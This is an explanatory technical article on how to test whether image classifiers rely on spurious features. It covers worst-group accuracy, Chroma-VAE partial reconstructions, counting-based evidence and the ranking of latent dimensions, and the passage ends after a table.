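# Checking whether a classifier depends on a spurious feature: partial reconstructions, latent resampling and saliency maps

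## What does it mean for a classifier to depend on a spurious feature?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "pneumonia" or "blond". A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels that people have attached to thousands or millions of example pictures. Nothing in this procedure specifies which part of the picture the label refers to, so the network may learn to use some other part that happens to correlate with the label.

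A common example comes from chest X-rays. Hospitals diagnose pneumonia at different rates, and their scans contain hospital-specific metal tokens. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that learned to detect the tokens instead of signs of pneumonia. The token is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. A shadow on the lung would be a *core feature*, one that the task is really about.

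Telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Statistics alone aren't quite enough. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries no such extra information once the model is in use. That definition fits the hospital token but leaves out some clear cases. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and, in one version, a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The garment always matched the label, so the digit could add no further information about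 it. When the digit also always matched the label, the networks relied on the digit alone. Most people would call that a shortcut, and the looser definition counts it as one.

Some features are only partly spurious. Age changes a patient's risk of many diseases, but a network may also use age in ways that fail at another hospital. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat the influence of such a feature as the sum of both effects.

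### Correlation, encoding, dependence

A network works in stages. Its earlier layers, the *encoder*, turn the image into a vector of numbers, which goes by the name of *representation* or *latent code*. The last layer or layers, the *classifier head*, compute the output from that vector and see nothing else. So a person who complains that a model "has a hospital-tag problem" could mean any of these:

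- **Correlation.** The tag goes with the label in the data. This is a fact about the dataset, and anyone with the labels can count it.
- **Encoding.** The representation contains the tag, in the sense that someone could recover from the vector whether the image had one. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that learns to do exactly that.
- **Dependence.** Changing the tag, and nothing else, changes the output.

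A classifier can depend on a spurious feature only if its code encodes the feature at least partly, because the code is the head's only input. Neither correlation nor encoding guarantees dependence, as a classifier with two weights can show.

Let the label y be +1 for blond hair and −1 for dark, with both equally common. The code holds two numbers: c, the hair colour as measured by the encoder, and s, which is +1 if the photo has a certain stamp and −1 if not. In the training data, c agrees with the label in only 90% of photos because of bad lighting and labelling mistakes. The stamp value s also agrees with the label in 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The head computes the score a·c + b·s and predicts "blond" if it is positive.

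| Weights (a, b) | Score of a photo with c = +1 when the stamp goes | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy where stamp and label disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | stays at 1 | 90% | 90% |
| (1, 0.5) | falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| (0.5, 1) | falls from 1.5 to −0.5 | 90% | 0% |

With weights (1, 0), the stamp is correlated with the label and encoded in the code, but the classifier does not depend on it, since removing it does not change the output. Correlation and encoding can also occur without each other. If the encoder output only c, the stamp would still be correlated with the label but would not be encoded. If someone reassigned the stamps by coin toss, the original encoder would still encode them, but they would no longer be correlated with the label. The head with weights (0.5, 1) would still depend on the stamp after this reassignment, because dependence is a property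 of the weights, not the data.

In the middle row, a borderline case, the stamp moves the score but never far enough to change the label. Whether this counts as dependence depends on which output we consider, since the change matters to a doctor who reads the probability but is invisible to anyone who reads only the final label.

All three heads are right 90% of the time, and no classifier can do better on these data. When c and s disagree, either label is equally likely. A logistic regression fitted to the data would put equal weight on both features (ln 9, or about 2.2, each). Predictive power alone doesn't determine which feature a real network relies on more. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) adds a second factor, "availability", meaning whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictive power alone would suggest.

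Real networks are more complex than the toy model's two-weight sum, but they can behave similarly. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that they could closely approximate a network's class scores by adding its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

The same separations occur in trained models. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired target sounds with irrelevant background sounds in the training data, then tested each model with and without the background. Some models, including those for applause paired with laughter and birds paired with wind, performed better when the background was present. The dog-and-clock pair showed no evidence of a shortcut, although its training data had the same kind of built-in correlation.

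Brown and colleagues report a case in which age was both correlated with the label and encoded in the network. In their skin-condition data, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and a probe could predict age from the network with a mean error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for guessing the average age. The network also performed unevenly across ages, but strengthening or weakening the encoding of age did not systematically change that unevenness. They tested fairness, which is narrower than dependence as defined here, so age may still have affected individual predictions.

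Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found that probes recovered a patient's sex with a score of 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting the linear trace of sex from the representation lowered the score for disease findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.774), but removing it lowered the score by 0.018. A nonlinear probe could still recover sex after the subtraction, so the result rules out only linear use of sex.

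The three claims can be related. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested all three for traces that people cannot see, such as JPEG compression settings. They gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied how often its images received it. As the correlation between class and setting rose, the networks encoded the setting more strongly, and it interfered more with object recognition. This may be why people conflate the claims. But when the group trained networks on captioned photos and varied the correlation between topic and camera data, interference rose with the correlation while the encoding results were less conclusive.

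### Encoders that come with a decoder

A code is only a list of numbers, so it helps to have a way back from code to picture. An autoencoder has one: the encoder compresses the image and a second network, the *decoder*, rebuilds it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), in which the code is random. For each image x the encoder puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension. The code z is a draw from that distribution, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training maximises

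ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term, the reconstruction term, averages, over draws of z, the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image. It is high when the code holds enough information to rebuild the image. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z | x), is from a fixed *prior*, p(z), normally a standard normal in every dimension. The whole expression is called the "evidence lower bound" (ELBO) because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the model, which is intractable to compute directly.

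For normal distributions, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) summed over dimensions. A dimension that doesn't depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1 and adds nothing to the sum. A dimension that encodes a yes-or-no fact by putting its mean at +1 or −1, with σ = 0.2, adds about 1.6. Encoding the fact lowers the training loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than that.

Yang and colleagues describe how to attach a classifier. The head reads the latent mean μ(x) and not the random draw, so an image always gets the same prediction. Training then minimises

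−Σ [ELBO(x) + λ log p(y | x)],

where the sum runs over the training examples and p(y | x) is the probability that the head gives to the correct label. The multiplier λ is there for balance. The log-probability of an image with thousands of pixels is a far larger number than that of a single label, and without λ it would swamp the label term.

In a model of this kind, finding a feature in the code is only weak evidence that the classifier depends on it. The reconstruction term rewards the code for recording a hospital tag that appears in the image, whether or not the head uses it. Making the code describe the whole image also didn't steer the head away from shortcuts in experiments by Yang and colleagues. They used coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and whose shape agreed 75% of the time. A VAE classifier scored 89.0% on ordinary test data and 13.2% on a test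 set that reversed the link between colour and label. A plain classifier scored 87.8% and 17.8%.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The reversed test set exposed those models. Test data is usually a random part of the dataset, so it carries the same correlation as the rest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used microscope images of tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. They took 98% of the cancerous samples from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other. Their network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but these had the same arrangement. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing.

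The standard remedy is to divide the test data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and to score each group separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this for Waterbirds, where the groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the scores:

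worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (share of images in g with the correct prediction).

In the toy example, worst-group accuracy is 90% for weights (1, 0) and 0% for weights (0.5, 1), although ordinary accuracy is the same. For a standard network on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Delzer and Bender's tissue classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 9.2%.

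A classifier can have low worst-group accuracy without depending on a spurious feature, because the worst group may simply be rare or hard. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore goes too far in stating that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious attributes. CelebA's training set, for example, has only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 photos. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified at least 99.9% of even the worst group in training, so they had fitted those examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Showing that the spurious feature is responsible requires comparing images that differ only in that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the backgrounds caused most of the worst-group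 errors in that dataset.

A classifier can also depend on a spurious feature despite high worst-group accuracy. The toy head with weights (1, 0.5) has 90% accuracy in every group, even though the stamp shifts every score. Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method for reducing shortcuts on Waterbirds, judged by worst-group accuracy, was the second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++.

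### When there are too few counterexamples

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires images in which the spurious feature and the label disagree, and annotations that identify them. Both tend to be scarce when the correlation is strong. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land among its 4,795 training images. Delzer and Bender used a validation set of 200 images, with two per minority group, to imitate the conditions of medical research. With two images, a group can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both right. In one of their synthetic tasks, worst-group accuracy was 0% on the validation set and 12.0% on the large test set. In a hair-colour task, it was 50% in validation and 38.2% in testing.

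Delzer and Bender note that group annotations are rarely available in practice. They tried to produce them automatically by clustering pictures of what the network had responded to, but could not get usable group labels for either version of the hair-colour task. If the feature and the label agree in every image, the dataset contains no exceptions to mark.

Other checks can use whatever images are available, so they don't require a set of labelled counterexamples. One can add or remove the feature in the image itself, replace part of the latent code and see how the decoded picture or the prediction changes, or compute a *saliency map*, which scores each region of the image by its contribution to the output. To use these checks, someone has to be able to name the suspected feature, and usually to point to it.

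Finding a feature that nobody suspects is harder. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who is given a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. She has no reason to inspect tagged images in particular, and on untagged ones the explanations of a faulty network can look much like those of a sound one. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods they tested helped people who had not been told what to look for.

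*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for spurious features without first listing suspects. A program captions a large set of images, and the researchers then check which words appear unusually often in the captions of the images that a model ranks highest for a query. For "good person", one model favoured smiling faces. The method can only find features that a caption would mention, and ordinary captions don't mention the JPEG settings that Stojnić and colleagues found to affect image recognition.

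## How is a partial reconstruction made, and what does it show?

A partial reconstruction is the image a decoder produces from a latent code after part of the code is replaced with random numbers. If the hospital tag still appears whichever random numbers are used, the part of the code that was kept probably encodes the tag. If the tag appears with some random numbers but not others, it was probably encoded in the part that was replaced. The procedure is easiest to follow in Chroma-VAE, which Yang and colleagues designed so that a shortcut would be encoded in a known part of the code.

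### Dividing the code

Chroma-VAE is a VAE with a classifier head, except that its code has two parts, z1 and z2. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder turns an image x into latent means μ1(x) and μ2(x).
2. The decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw of the whole code. The reconstruction loss sends its corrections back through both parts.
3. The head predicts the label from μ1(x) alone. The label loss sends its corrections back through z1 only. (The two parts share the encoder's earlier layers, so the labels can still affect z2 indirectly.)
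4. Once this training ends, the encoder stays fixed. A new classifier learns to predict the label from μ2(x), and the old head is no longer needed.

The new classifier is the point of the exercise. If the shortcut sits in z1, a classifier that sees only z2 can't use it.

Training favors storing the shortcut only in z1, because that gives the lowest total loss. Suppose a small blue patch appears mostly on photos of blond people. The decoder can reconstruct the patch from information in either z1 or z2. Storing whether the patch is present in one dimension of either part adds about 1.6 to the divergence term, as in the earlier calculation. In z2 this information lowers only the reconstruction loss, while in z1 it also lowers the label loss. Once it is in z1, a second copy in z2 would add another 1.6 without giving the decoder any new information.

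Hair colour also predicts the label, so by the same reasoning z1 would encode it too. But hair colour adds little information about the label once the patch is known. If 90% of blond photos have a patch and no others do, a head that predicts "blond" exactly when there is a patch misclassifies only the 10% of blond photos without one. A blue square in a fixed place is also much easier to compute from pixels than hair colour, which varies with lighting, hats and backgrounds.

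Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give this preference for easy features a formula. They treat a trained network as a compressor that pays once for its rule and again for every image on which the rule predicts poorly:

total cost = L + N·D.

Here L is the length of the rule in bits, N is the number of training images, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch rule takes 50 bits and has D = 0.05, while the hair rule takes 2,050 bits and has D = 0.01. The patch rule has the smaller total, L + ND, up to N = 2,000/0.04 = 50,000 images. Above that, the hair rule does. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched from one feature to another in the order that the formula predicts. If the head of a Chroma-VAE behaves the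 same way, a larger training set should put more information about hair colour into z1.

All this makes the split likely, but nothing in the loss prevents z2 from also encoding the patch. Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) found this problem with photographs of the retina in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*. Their latent code had one part with age labels, one with camera labels, and a third without labels for whatever else the decoder needed. A simple classifier could still recover the camera from the unlabelled part, which plays the role of z2. Recovery dropped when they added a penalty on the distance correlation between the parts, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the parts are independent. Their generator was not a VAE and had no divergence term to penalise a second copy, so Chroma-VAE may leak less.

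Chroma-VAE has no penalty of this kind, although methods that split a latent code now typically include one, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026). *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) argues that the split fails when the shortcut is absent or entangled with the image's content, a problem discussed in a later section.

### The blue-patch experiment

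Two kinds of partial reconstruction are possible, depending on which part stays. Writing D for the decoder and ε for a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution N(0, I), they are

x̃1 ~ D(μ1(x), ε), which keeps z1 and replaces z2,

x̃2 ~ D(ε, μ2(x)), which keeps z2 and replaces z1.

Each new ε gives a new picture from the same photo. (Whether N(0, I) is the right noise is a question for later.)

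Yang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, with "blond" or "not blond" as the label. They pasted a 10-by-10-pixel blue square onto 90% of the blond photos and gave the model 128 latent dimensions, half for z1 and half for z2. They then drew both kinds of sample for a patched photo of a blond celebrity.

With z1 kept, the samples showed faces that varied in hair colour and didn't resemble the celebrity, but all had the blue patch. With z2 kept, the samples looked very like the original photo and were still blond. None of the published z2 samples has a patch, though the group mentions that patches appeared in others "with small probability".

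So z1 kept the patch and lost most of the face, while z2 did roughly the reverse. The variety of hair colours is the most telling result, because the z1 head had supposedly learned to recognise hair colour.

However, a feature that appears in every sample may not come from z1, the part that was held fixed. Every sample also showed a face, but this doesn't mean that z1 encodes one, because the decoder has only ever produced faces. The patch is different because the decoder was also trained on many photos without one.

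Yang and colleagues also applied the procedure to photos of celebrities. They trained a model to predict whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive, using only photos in which attractiveness and smiling always went together. For a test photo of an attractive person who was not smiling, none of the samples that kept z1 showed a smile, while some of those that kept z2 did.

### Moving the patch to the other class

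Yang and colleagues also measured the classifiers' accuracy when the patch moved, which is a useful check because pictures can mislead. They used three versions of the test data: one with the patch on every blond photo, one with no patches, and one with the patch on every non-blond photo. A classifier that follows only the patch would get everything wrong on the last version.

| Classifier | Patch on all blond photos | No patches | Patch on all other photos |
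|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.83% | 90.90% | 4.45% |
| VAE classifier, undivided code | 99.65% | 89.47% | 4.69% |
| Chroma-VAE, head on z1 | 99.64% | 92.33% | 6.03% |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on z2 | 95.57% | 91.82% | 87.24% |
| Network trained without patches | 95.58% | 94.57% | 92.07% |

The z1 head depended on the patch almost as much as the ordinary network did, as the pictures had suggested. The z2 classifier still performed well. The middle column is a weaker test than it looks, because most people in CelebA aren't blond, and a network that predicts "not blond" whenever the patch is missing classifies all of them correctly.

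The improvement came from dividing the code, since the undivided VAE classifier failed like the ordinary network. Training a VAE without labels and then fitting a classifier to its code didn't help much either, as that classifier scored 9.86% with the patch on the wrong class.

The z2 classifier was still less accurate than the network trained without patches. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to z1 having captured some useful information about hair along with the patch. They also note that the two were almost equally accurate when all blond photos had patches (95.57% and 95.58%), and infer that the z2 classifier got no unfair help from the patch.

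The rest of the table makes that inference doubtful. After removing the patches from the blond photos, the z2 classifier's score fell by 3.75 points, while that of the network trained without patches fell by only 1.01. Adding patches to the other photos lowered the scores by a further 4.58 and 2.50 points, respectively. So the patch affected the z2 classifier more than it affected a network that had no patches to learn from. These are single figures with no spread across training runs, and the gaps are small. But the gaps suggest that z2 contains some information about the patch, even though the published samples from z2 show no visible patch.

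### Adding a decoder to a finished classifier

Most classifiers in use have no decoder and no divided code, but one can train a decoder for them afterwards. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the patched photos, froze it, and then trained a separate decoder to rebuild each photo from the numbers in one hidden layer. Because the network was frozen, the reconstruction loss could not add anything to what the layer had kept after training on labels.

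The decoder reconstructs the photo from the whole layer, with no randomness, and the check is to see which parts of the photo it reproduces. It reproduced the patch in sharp detail but the faces poorly. The faces were even worse when the photo had a patch, because the decoder then drew much the same face whoever was in the photo. Yang and colleagues conclude that the layer had mainly encoded whether there was a patch.

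A plausible reason for the difference between patched and unpatched photos is that the patch alone determines the label, so distinguishing one patched photo from another doesn't lower the label loss. The network still has to use the hair to classify an unpatched photo, because a few of the people in these photos are blond.

The contrast between a sharp patch and a vague face somewhat overstates how much more the layer retains about the patch. A decoder can redraw a square of fixed colour in a fixed place from one yes-or-no fact, whereas a face requires many facts, and a decoder missing some of them will produce something like an average face. A layer could therefore hold a fair amount of information about hair colour and still yield a poor reconstruction of the face.

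The choice of layer also matters. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of a network on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it, then measured how much each block reduced accuracy. One of their shortcuts was a handwritten digit in the corner of the image, similar to the blue patch. No single block was responsible for the loss. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core one. This is consistent with the poorly reconstructed faces, if the decoded layer was deep. The pattern varied a lot between datasets and architectures, so one can't assume it holds for a new network.

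Deep layers lose detail even when a network has not learned a shortcut. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that they generally keep the meaning of an image but lose its appearance and layout. A vague reconstruction from a deep layer is therefore normal, and attributing the vagueness to a shortcut requires a comparison with a network trained on clean data.

### Stronger decoders

The decoders in these experiments were small. Other groups have used much better ones, mostly diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

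Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model to draw images from a frozen network's representation. The model draws a different image on every run, so they compared many images drawn from the same representation. They took features that all the images shared to be encoded in the representation, and features that varied to be missing from it. They also passed the new images back through the frozen network, and the resulting representations were nearly always closest to the one they had started from. In their samples, networks trained on labels appeared to have dropped details of background and style that networks trained without labels had kept.

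In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained an add-on that steers an existing image generator with features from a frozen ImageNet classifier. The features came from the last layer that still keeps track of position. For the best of their three classifiers, 81% of the decoded images got the same top prediction as the original photo.

A feature that is missing from the decoded picture may well be present in the code. Neukirch and colleagues' results include an example from a ResNet50, one of the older networks they tested. Its head receives only the average of the features over all positions in the image, so this average completely determines the prediction. Yet when they decoded images from the average, only 22% got the original top prediction, compared with 63% for images decoded from the full features. The average contained the information behind the prediction, but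 the decoder failed to draw it.

The sharper images have a different drawback, because they are made from features that contain more information than the head receives. If a tag appears in the correct corner of such an image, the layer's features encode its position, but averaging removes that information before it reaches the head.

Reconstructions can also be made with a plain decoder instead of a diffusion model. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained one on 115,000 photos and used the quality of its output to measure how much information an encoder keeps about an image. They compared SigLIP, which had learned only to match images with captions, with SigLIP2, which has the same design but was also trained on tasks such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Images reconstructed from SigLIP2's features were closer to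 the originals at every resolution. They also found a rotation of the feature vectors that swapped red and blue in the decoded image, so it should be possible to edit a colour shortcut in a frozen representation in the same way.

Neukirch and colleagues had to train a new decoder for every network and layer, and each took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards. They tested only natural images and note that a suitable pretrained generator may not exist in other fields. This could limit the method's use on X-rays. Instead of training a decoder, Shirahama and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, guide an existing generator, as it produces an image, towards one whose features match a chosen vector.

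In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) decode an image from both the frozen representation and a noise code computed from the original photo. The noise code supplies details that the representation doesn't specify, such as pose, layout and texture. This helps with editing because everything except the edited feature tends to stay the same. But it can make a partial reconstruction misleading, because a patch that survives in the picture may have come from the noise code even if the representation contains no trace of it. Bender and colleagues therefore count an edit only if the real classifier changes its prediction on the new image and the frozen encoder's output shows that the intended feature changed.

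### When the decoder fills in the gaps

A good generator has learned what images usually look like, so it draws a plausible one even if the latent code contains very little information. Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from a brain scan have repeatedly found this problem in a similar set-up, with brain activity in place of the latent code. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that methods built on generative AI gave realistic images but generalised poorly. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review, explains that as the signal gets weaker, the output stays just as realistic but drifts towards a typical image of whatever category the generator has inferred.

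A partial reconstruction can show a shortcut feature that is missing from the code. For example, a generator trained on X-rays in which a metal token usually accompanies one hospital's style of image may draw the token even when the code contains the style but not the token.

*BrainBits* (2024) proposes two reference points for judging a reconstruction, and both also apply to partial reconstructions. The random baseline is what the generator produces with no useful signal, and the ceiling is what it produces from a perfect code. In that paper, the baseline scored far higher than most people would expect, and the ceiling scored far lower than they would expect on some measures.

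In the patch experiment, the ceiling is how often the patch appears when the complete code is decoded. If the patch is missing even then, its absence from a partial reconstruction means nothing. The baseline is how often the patch appears when the remaining code has no information about it, which has to be estimated by counting.

### Counting instead of looking

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a convincing output is strong evidence only if it would rarely appear when the thing it supposedly shows is absent. They express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the output if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If both probabilities are 90%, the ratio is 1 and the output is no evidence for the claim, however good it looks.

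Applied to partial reconstructions, this calls for two rates:

a = share of samples that show the patch when the source photo had it,

b = share of samples that show the patch when the source photo lacked it.

If the part of the code that was kept contains no information about the patch, then a and b are equal. They may still be above zero, because the decoder draws a patch whenever the random half of the code happens to encode one. In a VAE whose codes fill the prior evenly, this should happen about as often as patches occur in the training data.

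Suppose someone takes 200 photos of blond people and makes two versions of each, one with the patch and one without. They draw ten samples per version, using the same ten sets of random numbers for both, and a program checks the corner of every sample for a blue square. Each rate is then based on 2,000 samples.

| Part kept (invented numbers) | Patch in source (a) | No patch in source (b) | Difference | Ratio a/b |
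|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 96 points | 49 |
| z2 of model A | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 0 points | 1 |
| z2 of model B | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 12 points | 5 |

In both models A and B, the patch appears in some samples from patched photos but is missing from most, so these samples alone don't show whether z2 contains the patch. In model B it does, since a sample is five times as likely to have a patch if the source photo had one, but the counts for model A give no sign of the patch in z2.

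The published evidence on Chroma-VAE is thin on this point. Yang and colleagues describe z2 as *uncorrelated* with the patch because samples that keep z2 may or may not contain it. This describes a in words but leaves out b. A low a is consistent with z2 carrying no information about the patch, but if b is even lower, z2 does carry some. The smile example has the same gap. If half of all samples smile regardless of the source photo, z2 contains nothing about smiling, but checking this would require samples from a smiling photo.

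The number of samples also matters. If the true rate were 5%, a row of eight samples would contain no patch about two times in three. Ten samples from one photo also provide less information than one sample from each of ten photos, because they share the same kept code. Error bars should therefore be calculated with the photo as the unit, which gives 200 pairs in the example, not 2,000 independent results.

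Using two versions of the same photo also keeps hair colour the same in both groups. In the training data, only blond people have patches, so sorting existing photos by patch would make the patched group entirely blond and the other group almost entirely not. z2 contains hair colour, and the decoder may have learned that patches go with blond hair. It could then draw more patches for the patched group even if z2 contained no trace of the patch. For a feature that can't be pasted in or removed cleanly, such as a smile, the next best option is to compare photos that have the same label.

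Equal rates still don't prove that z2 contains no information about the patch. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite the data-processing inequality, under which later steps can lose information about a source but never add any. The samples therefore put only a lower limit on what the code contains. In model B, with equal numbers of patched and unpatched photos, a single sample carries about 0.03 bits about whether the source had a patch, out of a possible 1 bit, so the code contains at least that much and could contain much more. A decoder that has always been able to get the patch from z1 may not use a faint second copy in z2, while a classifier trained on z2 does. That would explain how Chroma-VAE's z2 samples could look free of the patch while its z2 classifier still reacted to it.

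### A picture of one model

A partial reconstruction describes only the model whose code went into the decoder, not other classifiers trained on the same data. If a hospital trains a Chroma-VAE on its X-rays and finds the metal token in z1, this shows that the token was easy to learn and useful for predicting the label. It doesn't show whether the network the hospital actually uses has also learned the token.

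*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports that the latent dimension holding a spurious feature can change from one training run to the next, even for models of the same kind. Networks with different designs or different amounts of training data may not learn the same feature at all.

In the patch experiment, the ordinary network and the z1 head behaved alike when the patch moved to the other class, with results of 4.45% and 6.03% respectively. Testing both on the altered photos showed this similarity. The samples from z1 could not have shown it, because the ordinary network was not used to make them.

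## Which latent dimensions hold the spurious feature?

Chroma-VAE is trained to encode the shortcut in z1, so anyone inspecting the model knows roughly where to look. In an ordinary VAE, any latent dimension could encode the hospital tag, or several could share it. To find them, one can change the feature in the input and see which latent means change, rank the dimensions by their correlation with the label or by how far apart they place the classes, or vary one dimension at a time and look at the decoded images.

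### The coloured digits

The usual test case is a set of coloured handwritten digits, because its makers decide exactly how well each feature predicts the label. Yang and colleagues and *Shortcut Invariance* both build it in the same way from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Digits 0–4 get the label 0 and digits 5–9 get the label 1.
2. Each label then flips with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label.
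3. Each digit gets a colour, green for 0 and red for 1. The colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the shifted test set.

Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that uses only the shape can't score above 75%. One that uses only the colour scores 90% on ordinary data and 10% on the shifted test.

For binary features whose two values are equally common, the correlation is twice the agreement rate, minus one. "Shape class" below means whether the digit is 5 or higher.

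| Pair | Agreement in training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and label | 90% | 0.8 |
| Shape class and label | 75% | 0.5 |
| Colour and shape class | 70% | 0.4 |

### Flipping the colour

Colour is easy to edit, so one can measure directly where the code stores it. Yang and colleagues made a copy of the training set in which every digit had the other colour. They ran both versions through the encoder and computed, for each latent dimension j,

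shift_j = average over images of |μ_j(x) − μ_j(x′)|,

where x′ is the recoloured version of x. Their model had 8 dimensions in z1 and 24 in z2, and the z2 dimensions moved less.

This is the most direct of the four methods. The two images differ only in colour, so nothing else can cause the shift, and the calculation doesn't use the label. But the raw shift depends on the scale of the dimension. Suppose a dimension has a standard deviation of only 0.02 among digits of the same colour, and the flip moves it by 0.1. The shift would look negligible, but a classifier could predict the colour from that dimension with more than 99% accuracy. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation within one colour would correct for this. The correction matters for Chroma-VAE because *Shortcut Invariance* argues that z2 holds a shrunken copy of the shortcut.

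Small shifts can also add up. If each of the 24 dimensions in z2 separated the colours by half a standard deviation, any one of them would identify the colour only 60% of the time. All 24 together would identify it 89% of the time, assuming independent normal variation. A probe that reads all the dimensions together would detect this combined effect, but someone looking at a list of individual shifts could easily miss it.

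### Ranking dimensions by the label

Many features are harder to edit than colour. The next two methods need only the labels that the dataset already has. *Shortcut Invariance* gives each dimension the score

v_j = |corr(μ_j, y)|,

the absolute correlation between its latent mean and the label across the training images. The paper's training method, SITAR, then adds the most noise to the highest-scoring dimensions, so that the classifier learns to rely on them less.

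To check the score, the group trained a β-VAE on the coloured digits without labels. A β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the divergence term by a chosen number β, set to 2 here. One dimension scored about 0.72. A dimension that encodes only colour can score at most 0.8, so this one followed colour closely. Varying it changed the colour but largely preserved the shape. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, varying the top-scoring dimension mainly changed the person's apparent gender.

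*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, from 2023, ranks dimensions in two other ways. The first compares how each latent mean is distributed in different classes, using the Wasserstein distance W. This is the average distance that the values of one class would have to move to reproduce the distribution of the other. With more than two classes, the largest distance counts:

distance_j = max over classes a, b of W(p(μ_j | y = a), p(μ_j | y = b)).

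Unlike a correlation, this also detects dimensions where two classes have the same average but different spreads. For the second ranking, the group froze the encoder, trained a linear layer to predict the label from the code, and added up the absolute weights on each dimension.

Scale affects these two rankings in opposite directions. Doubling all the values of a dimension doubles its Wasserstein distance but halves the weight it needs for the same effect. The group reduced this problem by tuning each model until every dimension had roughly the variance of the prior. Two dimensions that hold the same information can also split the weight between them, so that both rank too low by weight.

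| Dataset | Spurious feature | Rank by class distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Photos of lemons | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Genuine and fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

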